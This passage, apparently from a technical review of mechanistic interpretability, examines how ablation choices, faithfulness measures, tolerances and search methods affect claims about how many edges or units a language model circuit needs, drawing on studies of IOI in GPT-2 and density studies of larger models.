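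Conmy and colleagues had compared three search methods, all based on patching, using the circuit with this edge as the right answer. None fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the right answer and adapted the two methods that select whole units so that they selected edges instead. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

### How far the choice can move a score

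Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores are sensitive to how researchers ablate. They identified six choices that define an ablation test, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate units or edges. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

They then rescored the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues. Its original score, 87% of the model's logit difference, came from mean-ablating whole heads. The circuit scored higher when they ablated edges instead. Replacing the means with outputs from individual sentences gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the scores.

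Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis keeps those edges at those positions and ablates all others. The median score in this test was well over 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. The circuit therefore does the task well but is not a faithful copy of the model.

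The average also hid large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A percentage can get this large when the full model's output for the right name is barely higher than for the other name, because the denominator is then close to zero.

For the same reason, it matters whether you average before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

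The circuit's score also depended on the number of sentences used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. An average over a few sentences may still contain information about the particular names in them.

### Optimal ablation

Replacing a unit's output can do two kinds of damage, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the unit carried about the input, and spoofing inserts misleading information in its place. For example, if an attention head copies the name "Mary" and an analyst replaces its output with one from another sentence, the network loses "Mary" and may also receive "Tom".

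Mean ablation can also disrupt the network. If a unit outputs 1 on half the inputs and 5 on the rest, mean ablation replaces its output with 3. Later layers never received a 3 from this unit during training, so they may respond to it unpredictably.

Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. They replace the unit's output with the constant that does the least damage:

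a* = the value of a that minimises g(a), where g(a) = E[L(M(X; a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the full model's output, M(X; a) is its output when the unit is fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No other replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss. Zero ablation gives g(0), mean ablation gives g at the mean, and resample ablation gives the average of g over the values the unit takes. None of these can be below the minimum of g. The same argument applies to a whole set of removed units if the analyst optimises their constants together.

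The choice of ablation method matters for density claims because any circuit that meets a tolerance under zero, mean or resample ablation also meets it under optimal ablation, provided the loss is the same. The smallest circuit that meets the tolerance is therefore never larger under optimal ablation than under the other three. This argument doesn't extend to patching, because the matched prompt shares information with the original.

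Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The table gives each method's loss as a multiple of the loss under optimal ablation. The second column covers single heads and MLPs. The third covers the best 1,000-edge circuits they found, with a separate search for each ablation method.

| Ablation | Median single unit | Circuit of 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | not compared |
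| Resample | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Patching | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 1 | 1 |

For a typical unit, about two thirds of the loss under mean ablation was avoidable, and Li and Janson attribute all of this avoidable loss to spoofing. An analyst who used mean or resample ablation would need a larger circuit to meet the same tolerance, and could wrongly conclude from its size that the computation is dense.

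Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation evaluates hand-found circuits more fairly. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-found one. Under the other methods, even circuits smaller than the hand-found one had 84–85% less loss than it did. Li and Janson assume that the hand-found circuit contains the important parts, and conclude that the other methods exaggerate its loss. That assumption is open to doubt because Conmy and colleagues warn about missing edges.

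The optimised constants can also produce some of the output credited to the circuit. If the right answer is the same on every test input, a constant can supply it, and the smallest circuit that gives the right answer is empty. Mean ablation has a similar problem with a single prompt, because the mean is then the unit's actual output. Both methods need test inputs with different answers, such as a balanced set of "is" and "are" sentences.

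### Units that cancel each other out

All the replacements above ablate everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide units that matter. Suppose three units contribute +3, −3 and +1 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 1. Removing the first two together leaves the total at 1, so a circuit of only the third unit is perfectly faithful. It also passes the completeness test, because removing the third unit leaves 3 − 3 = 0. But removing only the first unit changes the total to −2, and removing only the second changes it to 4.

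Stochastic ablation would expose the problem some of the time. If r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the first two units that remain, the total is

1 + 3(r₁ − r₂)

When both shares are random, the total still averages 1, but it is negative 22% of the time. An adversary can make the total −2 by setting r₁ to 0 and r₂ to 1. The circuit has to include all three units to keep the total within 0.5 of its true value against an adversary.

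If the first two units cancel on every input, a description can leave them out and still predict every output. But suppose that on another input the contributions are +3, 0 and +1. The circuit for that input consists of the first and third units. Combining the circuits for both inputs would keep these two units and wrongly predict a total of 4 on the first input. Small circuits for single inputs can be combined into an account of the whole network only if adding parts from one circuit doesn't make another circuit's prediction wrong.

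### Ablating parts of the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made resistance to such partial removals a condition for the units themselves. They extend the approach of *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, and divide each weight matrix W into simple parts:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part reads the input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. The parts and the remainder Δ add up to the original weights. Any selection of these parts, unlike a transcoder, is a set of weights that the original architecture could have had.

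A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. During training, the model runs with masked weights:

W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

If g_c is 1, the part stays whole. If g_c is 0, r_c determines how much of it remains. The remainder Δ gets a mask too, with its importance fixed at 0. Training penalises high values of g_c and any difference between the masked and original models' outputs.

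An earlier version of the method used only random values of r_c. Bushnaq and colleagues found that adversarially chosen masks could then do more damage than random ones, so they added a second loss in which gradient ascent chooses r_c to increase the error.

If the only requirement is that the unimportant parts can all be removed together, an analyst could also meet it by inventing a separate part for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, then adding one more part to make the sum correct. This decomposition is like the earlier dictionary with one entry per input. It fails once parts made for other texts may be partly present, because they interfere with the output.

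Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 parts were important at each token, or 2.1% of those in use. A singular value decomposition of the same matrices could have up to 18,432 parts, which is more than the 9,972 in use, so the share isn't low because the count was padded with extra parts.

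The network that estimates importance is an easily overlooked drawback. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model has, and it can read later tokens as well as earlier ones. The reconstruction is also inexact. Loss rose from 2.71 for the original model to 2.84 under random masks, and to 2.94 when every part with an importance of 0 was fully removed.

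The effect of the ablation is clearest in circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts needed for this prediction, treating the other parts in three different ways, and then tested the resulting circuits.

| Treatment during the search | Parts in the circuit | "her" under complete removal | "her" under random masks | "her" under adversarial masks |
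|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts form two sensible pathways. One carries the fact that "princess" is female to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost". They also work on "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words, and the adversary can leave those parts running. Under adversarial masks, even the circuit of 150 parts gives a lower probability than the full model does, so it is probably incomplete.

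The comparison overstates the effect of the ablation, because Bushnaq and colleagues penalised size about eleven times as heavily when they searched for the six-part circuit. In a second example, where the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v", the size penalties differed by only a factor of two, and the circuits had 14 and 158 parts.

In the bracket example, Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs at the last token from the full model, and the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same outputs from the 158-part circuit, the probability stayed at about 1.000 with the rest of the network also removed, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks on the rest. Completely removing the rest of the network would therefore have led an analyst to discard parts that the full model needs.

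The larger circuit is still sparse. The princess prompt has three tokens before the prediction, with 9,972 parts at each token, so a circuit could include almost 30,000 parts. This one includes 150, or 0.5% of them.

Ablating weights doesn't require choosing a replacement activation, but removing a part still sets its contribution to zero. Parts with constant outputs therefore count as necessary, as they do under zero ablation. In the bracket circuit, removing one part that acts like a constant bias almost destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think this part mainly keeps later activations at their usual size.

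### When the adversary exploits noise

An adversary with enough freedom to choose which parts to remove would break correct circuits too. In superposition, parts that a network isn't using on an input still add a little interference. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each add 0.001 or −0.001 at random to a wrong answer's score. Their sum is typically around 0.1 in size, which is harmless if the right answer leads by 1. But an adversary can remove the 5,000 or so negative contributions and keep the positive ones, which add up to about 5 and make the wrong answer win. To prevent this, a circuit would have to include thousands of parts that the network hardly uses, so almost any network with superposition would look dense.

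Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem and address it by making the adversary use the same masks for every input in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. Interference has different signs on different inputs, so a mask that exploits it on one input does little on most others. In the example above, if the signs are independent across 128 inputs, the adversary's best shared choice adds only about 0.35 per input on average, instead of 5.

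They defend the restriction by considering how people would use a decomposition. An engineer who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same parts on every text. Disrupting one unrelated text by chance would be a minor fault, but disrupting many would mean the decomposition is wrong about which parts matter.

Even with shared masks, their decomposition was not very robust. They measured how far the output distribution moved from the original model's as the adversary took more optimisation steps:

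| Steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Because the masks had to work across 128 texts, interference on individual texts is unlikely to explain the whole failure. The average of 205 parts per token is therefore enough against a weak adversary but not a strong one. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a decomposition needs.

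Sharing masks across inputs also offers no protection when a circuit covers a single prompt, because there is only one input. The adversary in the princess example took only four steps, which limits how precisely it could exploit noise, but some of the 150 parts may still be included only to block interference.

### Choosing an ablation and reading the result

Zero ablation is appropriate if constant outputs belong to the behaviour. Otherwise, the analyst should use a mean or an optimised constant and state which inputs it comes from. The test should also use the same units and positions as the circuit's description, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

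The best ablation then depends on the claim. If the measure and tolerance stay the same, the sizes of the smallest circuits follow this order:

K(optimal) ≤ K(zero) ≤ K(adversarial)

The second inequality holds because an adversary can choose complete removal. Someone who claims that a computation is dense should therefore use optimal ablation, because if the circuit is large under optimal ablation, it is also large under zero, mean and resample ablation. For a claim of sparsity, they should use adversarial masks shared across many inputs.

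If a study has used several ablations and the circuit's size changes, the pattern suggests a cause:

- If the circuit is large under zero ablation and small under mean ablation, many units probably supply constants. The network needs their outputs, but the information about the input passes through few units.
- If it is large under resample ablation and small under optimal ablation, the replacement values are probably misleading the network, and the larger size is weak evidence of density.
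- If it is small under complete removal and large under adversarial masks, the removed units may cancel each other out, or the adversary may be exploiting noise. The analyst can repeat the search with masks shared across more inputs. A circuit that shrinks as inputs are added points to noise, and one that stays large points to cancellation.

If a circuit is large even under optimal ablation, constant outputs or misleading replacements can't explain its size. It could still be large because the tolerance is too strict or because the search missed a smaller circuit.

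## Choosing the measure of faithfulness and the tolerance

A circuit can exactly preserve a model's preference between two words and still get most of the model's prediction wrong. Suppose the right answer is word A and the wrong one is word B. The full model gives A a probability of 0.50, B 0.25, and all other words a combined 0.25. A circuit gives A 0.10, B 0.05, and the other words a combined 0.85, scaling up each of their probabilities by the same factor. The table compares the model and the circuit using five common measures, where P(v) is the full model's probability for word v and Q(v) is the circuit's.

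| Measure | Definition | Full model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | ln(P(A) / P(B)) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Task accuracy | share of prompts on which A beats B | right | right |
| Task loss | −ln P(A) | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| KL divergence | Σ P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)) | 0 | 0.90 |
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|P(v) − Q(v)\| | 0 | 0.60 |

For the circuit, Q replaces P in the first three rows. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence and total variation measure distance from the full model, so the full model scores 0 on both. The circuit is 100% faithful by logit difference, but by total variation, 60% of its probability would have to move to other outputs to match the full model.

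### What each measure leaves out

The logit difference depends only on the logits of A and B. This often helps, because a head that makes all names more likely raises both logits equally and leaves the difference unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. One reason is that each part of the network adds to the logit difference almost linearly, whereas adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

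Accuracy ignores the size of the margin. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that an intervention that halves every logit difference has a large effect but may not change a single answer. Accuracy also depends on which words the analyst compares. In the example, the probability of every other word grows 3.4 times, so any of them that started above 0.03 now beats A. If there is such a word, the circuit is right when the only candidates are A and B but wrong when they include the whole vocabulary.

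Task loss doesn't measure how a circuit distributes probability among the wrong answers. It also doesn't depend on the full model's output, so a circuit that does the task better than the model has a lower loss but isn't a more faithful copy.

KL divergence and total variation both cover the whole vocabulary but weight it differently. Suppose a circuit moves a probability of 0.01 from A to B, so that A falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and B rises from 0.25 to 0.26. The total variation is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Now suppose the circuit instead moves 0.01 to A from a rare word, whose probability falls to one in a million. The total variation is still 0.01, but the KL divergence is 0.082 nats, nearly 300 times as large.

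Total variation can also be small when the most likely word changes. If a model gives word A a probability of 0.31 and word B 0.30, and a circuit swaps the two probabilities, the total variation is only 0.01, even though the circuit's most likely word is B instead of A.

Numerical error can also make KL divergence measurements inaccurate. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested edge scores computed by ablating each edge and measuring the KL divergence. For IOI in GPT-2 small, about 19% of these scores were negative or more than 10% off at standard 32-bit precision. The 1,000 highest-scoring edges were still the correct ones, so the errors matter most when counting the many edges with tiny effects.

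### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Averages can hide a systematic failure. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked at the IOI prompts on which GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name. Only 884 in 100,000 prompts were of this kind, so they hardly affect an average. With mean ablation, the hand-found circuit of 26 heads had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 by logit difference. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but gave the same wrong answer on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

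Searching with a whole-distribution measure didn't solve this. Circuits from three automated methods that minimised KL divergence reproduced between 11% and 42% of the mistakes. In a follow-up with one of the methods, Zhang and colleagues gave the mistakes half the total weight during the search. The share reproduced rose from 9% to 37%, but agreement on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

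They had more success by adding to the hand-found circuit. Adding 63 units, each a head at one position, increased the share of mistakes it reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the rest fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The additions more than tripled the circuit's size, from 26 units to 89, but it is still sparse compared with the 3,600 units available to the search.

Circuits that meet an accuracy tolerance can also differ greatly in how closely they match the model's probabilities. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, and accepts a circuit if its accuracy is close enough to the original model's. All 24 circuits for subject-verb agreement passed, with a median accuracy of 0.777, compared with 0.764 for the original model. Their median KL divergence from the retrained model was 0.254, while the median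 for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits was 0.048.

### The density study

Kervadec and colleagues wanted a measure that covered everything a model predicts. They chose total variation over KL divergence because total variation can't exceed 1 and very unlikely words can't dominate it. They applied it to 13 Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia fragments of about 20 words each.

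For each fragment, they scored every edge by the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the vector it carries. They then worked backwards from the output at the last token, kept each edge they reached that scored above a threshold, and set all other edges to zero. Repeating this with 15 thresholds gave 15 subgraphs, from very small to nearly complete. They estimated ρ, the area under the error curve, by joining the measured points with straight lines.

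In all 13 models, the error fell roughly linearly as the subgraphs grew, without the sudden drop at a small size that one would expect if a compact circuit accounted for most of the output. The 30% figure for OLMo2-7B's most likely token is the average subgraph size at one threshold. The subgraphs at that threshold matched between the top 0% and the top 20% of the probability, so some of them may have missed even that token.

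Density varied widely between fragments. For OLMo2-7B, one fragment scored 0.5 and another 0.8. The same fragments tended to be dense across models, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. Density also correlated weakly with the model's uncertainty about the next word (0.06 to 0.28).

In a second experiment, Kervadec and colleagues had five models continue 660 prompts and measured the density for each generated word. Density was higher for rare words than for common ones in all five models, and in three of them it also fell as the text grew longer.

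Part of the link between density and rare words could come from the measure. A network with most of its edges removed may still tend to predict common words, so the error would start lower when the full model predicts a common word. If the error falls in a straight line from 0.6 instead of 1, the density is 0.3 instead of 0.5, although the network needs half of its edges to halve the error in both cases. Normalised faithfulness corrects for the lower starting error, but ρ doesn't.

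Kervadec and colleagues compared their subgraphs of OLMo2-7B with random connected subgraphs of the same size on 1,000 fragments. The random subgraphs always kept the residual connections, which carry each token's vector unchanged from one step to the next. Their subgraphs had lower error than the random ones at every size, which shows that the size of an edge's vector is informative. However, their subgraphs could still be much larger than the smallest possible ones.

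There is some reason to doubt the search that Kervadec and colleagues used. It adapts information flow routes, a method that scores edges by similarity instead of size. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), information flow routes did worse than random circuits on 3 of 11 combinations of model and task. Kervadec and colleagues changed the score because similarity predicted faithfulness poorly in their own tests. Apart from the search, the limitations they acknowledge are that zero ablation may push activations outside their normal range and that they tested only English text and transformers.

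### What the edge count can't detect

Kervadec and colleagues count one attention edge for each head and each pair of tokens, but only one MLP edge for each token. If each token attends to itself and the tokens before it, a 25-token fragment has 10,400 attention edges in a layer with 32 heads and 25 MLP edges, which are about 0.2% of the layer's total.

The density is therefore almost entirely a statement about attention. A subgraph could include every MLP in the model and still look extremely sparse.

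The method also cannot detect sparsity among neurons, because each MLP edge represents all of an MLP's neurons at one token. This study therefore could not have found the small circuits of MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues found.

### A follow-up with the opposite headline

A few months later, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) reported "pervasive sparsity". The study again used total variation and zero ablation, this time on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. About 0.1% of the edges were now enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1% recovered the top 40–60% of the probability. Beyond that, the error fell slowly, and matching more of the distribution took roughly ten times as many edges.

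Both studies include OLMo2-7B, and the estimate for its most likely token fell from 30% of the edges in the first to around 0.1% in the second. The main change was in how the researchers chose edges. In the second study, they divided each edge's score by the total for all edges entering the same node, and always added the highest-scoring edge available. The texts were also about twice as long, which gives each graph about four times as many attention edges. That could lower the shares, but not by a factor of 300.

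The smallest subgraphs that recovered the top token consisted of about 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges, even though attention edges make up over 99% of the full graph. Most of the edges in these subgraphs came from early layers. As the subgraphs grew, they included more attention edges and more of the later layers.

The density scores in the two studies may not be comparable. The follow-up describes its score as the area under the error curve with size on a logarithmic scale, which would give much more weight to small subgraphs. But its formula uses size on a linear scale, as the earlier study did.

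### Why one threshold is not enough

In the follow-up's results, the share of edges needed depends heavily on the tolerance. From the same set of subgraphs, an analyst could report 0.1% of the edges for the top token alone, 1% for about half of the probability, and a much larger share for a close match.

Averaging over all tolerances doesn't solve the problem, because very different networks can have the same average, as in these two invented examples. In the first, the error falls from 1 to 0.5 with the first 1% of edges, then in a straight line to 0 at 100%. In the second, it falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 at 51% of the edges.

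| Error curve | Density ρ | Edges needed for an error of 0.5 | Edges needed for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, then slow | 0.255 | 1% | 90% |
| Steady | 0.255 | 26% | 48% |

With a loose tolerance, the network with the steep curve looks far sparser than the other. With a strict tolerance, it looks denser than before, and the density score doesn't distinguish the two networks. A plot of error against circuit size shows how the comparison changes with the tolerance, if it has enough points at small sizes. On a linear axis, sizes below 1% occupy the first hundredth of the plot, so a logarithmic axis is better for finding small circuits.

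Mueller and colleagues also measure faithfulness at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that a comparison of search methods doesn't depend on one threshold. They then calculate two areas from the curve. If f(k) is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the areas are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they match the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD. CMD is the right score for a density claim because the aim is to reproduce the model, not improve on it.

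Both areas give 80% of their weight to circuits with more than a fifth of the edges, so they depend little on whether a tiny circuit works. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) gives small circuits more weight in its scores for this kind of comparison. Any weighting is a choice, and readers can apply their own if a study publishes the curve.

Errors on different prompts can also cancel in a curve of average faithfulness. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.5 on half the prompts and 1.5 on the other half, the average is a perfect 1, so it is better to calculate each prompt's distance from 1 before averaging.

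Someone who needs a single tolerance can base it on what the circuit is for. This is easier with total variation, which has a concrete meaning. An error of 0.05 means that, under the best possible pairing of random draws from the circuit and the model, the two give different words 5% of the time. If the error stays at 0.05 for 20 words, the paired texts match throughout only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A tolerance of 0.05 may therefore be fine for predicting one word but too loose for the claim that a circuit writes like the model.

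### Whether a circuit has to match the whole distribution

Kervadec and colleagues argue in both papers that degenerate circuits can pass narrow task measures. A heavily pruned model may keep the most likely word but flatten the rest of the distribution, which can make it repeat itself when it generates text. On this view, finding a small circuit that chooses correctly between "is" and "are" is little evidence of how much of the model is needed for normal text. In the worked example, a circuit with a perfect logit difference put 85% of the probability on words other than A and B, which supports their argument.

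However, a whole-distribution measure also counts errors in behaviour that the circuit was not meant to explain. After "The key to the cabinet", a model also gives some probability to "was", "in" and many other words. To match all of these probabilities, the circuit would have to include the parts of the model that determine the tense and whether the phrase continues, so it would no longer be specific to agreement. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about KL divergence, which tracks "lots of variation we may not care about".

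Whole-distribution measures can even give a better score to a circuit that gets the task wrong. Suppose a second circuit gives A 0.25, B 0.50 and the other words their original 0.25. It reverses the model's answer, but its total variation is 0.25 and its KL divergence is 0.17 nats. Both are much better than the 0.60 and 0.90 of the first circuit, which correctly ranks A above B.

The two sides are partly talking about different behaviours because, as Mueller and colleagues put it, the measure defines the task.

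A researcher can separate errors in the choice between A and B from errors in the rest of the distribution, because KL divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(P‖Q) = KL(pair or other) + P(pair) × KL(within the pair) + P(other) × KL(within the others)

The first part compares how much probability the model and the circuit give to A and B together. The second compares how they divide that probability between A and B, and the third compares how they divide the rest among the other words.

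| | Pair or other | Within the pair | Within the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with A 0.10, B 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Circuit with A 0.25, B 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

For a claim about agreement, only the second part has to be small. A large first part then indicates that the circuit has lost whatever makes the model expect a verb, which may or may not belong to the behaviour. All three parts have to be small for a claim about general text prediction.

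A researcher who finds a large circuit with a whole-distribution measure can investigate why it is large by checking how small the circuit could be if it only had to match the choice between A and B. If it could be far smaller, most of its units serve other predictions. If it would still have to be large, that is evidence that the network's computation of the choice is dense, though the search may have missed a smaller circuit.

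## Searching for the smallest circuit and allowing for redundancy

Kervadec and colleagues first estimated that OLMo2-7B needs 30% of its edges to produce its most likely token. When they changed how they chose edges, the estimate fell to about 0.1%. The model had looked dense because the first search missed far smaller circuits.

Any practical search gives only an upper bound on K, the size of the smallest circuit. If a search finds a faithful circuit of 500 edges, K is at most 500 but could be much smaller. Trying every possible circuit is infeasible because GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 edges, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 of them has more than 1,900 digits.

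### Four ways to search

Magnitude ranking, which Kervadec and colleagues used, keeps the edges that carry the largest vectors. It takes little compute but ignores what the vectors do, so an edge with a large constant vector ranks high even if it carries no information about the input.

Gradient attribution ranks edges by their estimated effect on the output. A common version, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses the gradient at a single point, so it can misestimate effects that level off, a problem that Integrated Gradients and RelP were designed to reduce. It also scores each edge with all the others in place, although an edge's effect can change once others are removed.

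Greedy pruning, as in ACDC, tests one removal at a time, so it can leave far too much in the circuit. In the earlier network whose units contribute +3, −3 and +1, removing any single unit changes the total, so a greedy search returns the whole network, even though the third unit alone gives the same total. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also constructs a small network in which greedy removal fails in this way. Greedy pruning can also remove too much. If 100 units each add 1% of the margin and the threshold is 2%, each removal falls below the threshold, and the search can delete all 100.

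Learned masks let the search consider all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a number z between 0 and 1 and pass on the mixture

z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ

where y is the normal signal and ỹ is the signal from a corrupted prompt. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the z values to keep the output close to the full model's and to turn off as many edges as possible. At the end, each z is rounded to 0 or 1.

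Bhaskar and colleagues compared three of these methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, with each method keeping 3.4% of the edges. The searches in this table used 200 example prompts.

| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69. An analyst who had only EAP or ACDC would therefore conclude that 3.4% of the edges is far too few. More data didn't help EAP, which scored 3.78 with 100,000 examples. In another comparison on the same task, ACDC needed 2.65 times as many edges as Edge Pruning to be equally faithful.

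The comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, because it optimises its masks directly to minimise the divergence used to score the circuits. The methods also performed more similarly on two simpler tasks, one of them a version of IOI with a single sentence template. Still, the circuits were scored on prompts not used in the search, so memorisation can't explain the gap.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues covers more models and tasks, and attribution and mask optimisation located circuits best on it. The attribution methods included versions that average the gradient over several points, which plain EAP doesn't do. But MIB ranks methods against each other, so even the top-ranked method may find circuits much larger than the smallest one. Its scores also give tiny circuits little weight, so a high rank is weak evidence that a method finds them.

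Learned masks also work on larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model, and gave the same answer as the full model on 90% of prompts. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

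### What is proved hard

Better methods can lower the upper bound, but probably no efficient method always finds the smallest circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the problem for multilayer perceptrons, using single neurons as units and zero ablation. The basic problem is to decide, given a network, one input and a number u, whether some circuit of at most u neurons produces the same output as the whole network on that input.

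They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long.

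Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even when the network's depth or the circuit's size is treated as a small parameter. Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not help either, because Adolfi and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of its size.

An efficient algorithm can meet a weaker goal, which is to find a circuit that works and identify one neuron in it whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call such circuits quasi-minimal, and argue that ACDC gives useful results because it is suited to finding them. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of unnecessary neurons, so its size is weak evidence about K.

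These worst-case results don't rule out that trained networks have some structure that makes small circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence suggests otherwise. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to searches among their neurons. Someone claiming that a computation is dense can't treat a failed search, however long, as proof that no small circuit exists.

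### Redundancy and distribution

Even a perfect search for the smallest faithful circuit can mislead us about how much of the network takes part. Suppose a network has five copies of a 20-unit mechanism. Any intact copy gives the full answer, and a copy with a missing unit gives nothing. A faithful circuit needs only 20 units, but a complete one has to include all 100. In a second network that also uses 100 units, each unit adds 1% of the margin between the right answer and the wrong one, so a circuit needs 90 of them to be 90% faithful.

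The first network is redundant and the second is distributed. Both use 100 units, and several tests tell them apart:

| Test | Five copies of 20 units | 100 units adding 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest units for 90% faithfulness | 20 | 90 |
| Score with 50 units kept at random | almost always 0 | 50% |
| Score after removing one unit | 100% | 99% |
| Score after removing one whole copy, or any 20 units | 100% | 80% |
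| Score after removing one unit from each copy, or any five units | 0 | 95% |

The most direct test is to remove the circuit and search again. In the redundant network, this finds a second circuit of 20 units, then a third, and so on until all five circuits are gone. In the distributed network, removing a 90-unit circuit leaves ten units that supply only 10% of the margin. Removing units one at a time is much less informative because every unit in the redundant network looks useless when tested this way.

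The usual completeness score can also miss redundancy. A 24-unit circuit made of one whole copy and one unit from each of the other four is perfectly faithful. Removing it breaks every copy, so the rest of the network scores the ideal 0. Yet the circuit omits 76 of the units that could do the job. Wang and colleagues' stricter test exposes the omission by removing the same units from the circuit and the full network. Removing one unit of the whole copy from both makes the circuit fail but leaves the full network with four working copies.

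Running that test on every subset of a circuit is hard in general, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that a closely related problem is hard. But it is feasible for small circuits, since a 20-unit circuit has only about a million subsets.

This weakness of the completeness score affects DiscoGP, a learned-mask method introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). DiscoGP sets removed edges to zero and trains the masks to make the circuit give the model's answer, reduce the rest of the network to chance performance, and keep the circuit small. In the five-copy network, these aims favour the 24-unit circuit over the complete one.

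Yu and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that the network "still retains adequate performance" after removal of the circuits found by earlier methods. Such performance would be a sign of redundancy. Without ACDC's circuit, GPT-2 small scored 54.6% on a set of agreement tasks and 50.6% on IOI, where guessing gives 50%. On factual questions it scored 5%.

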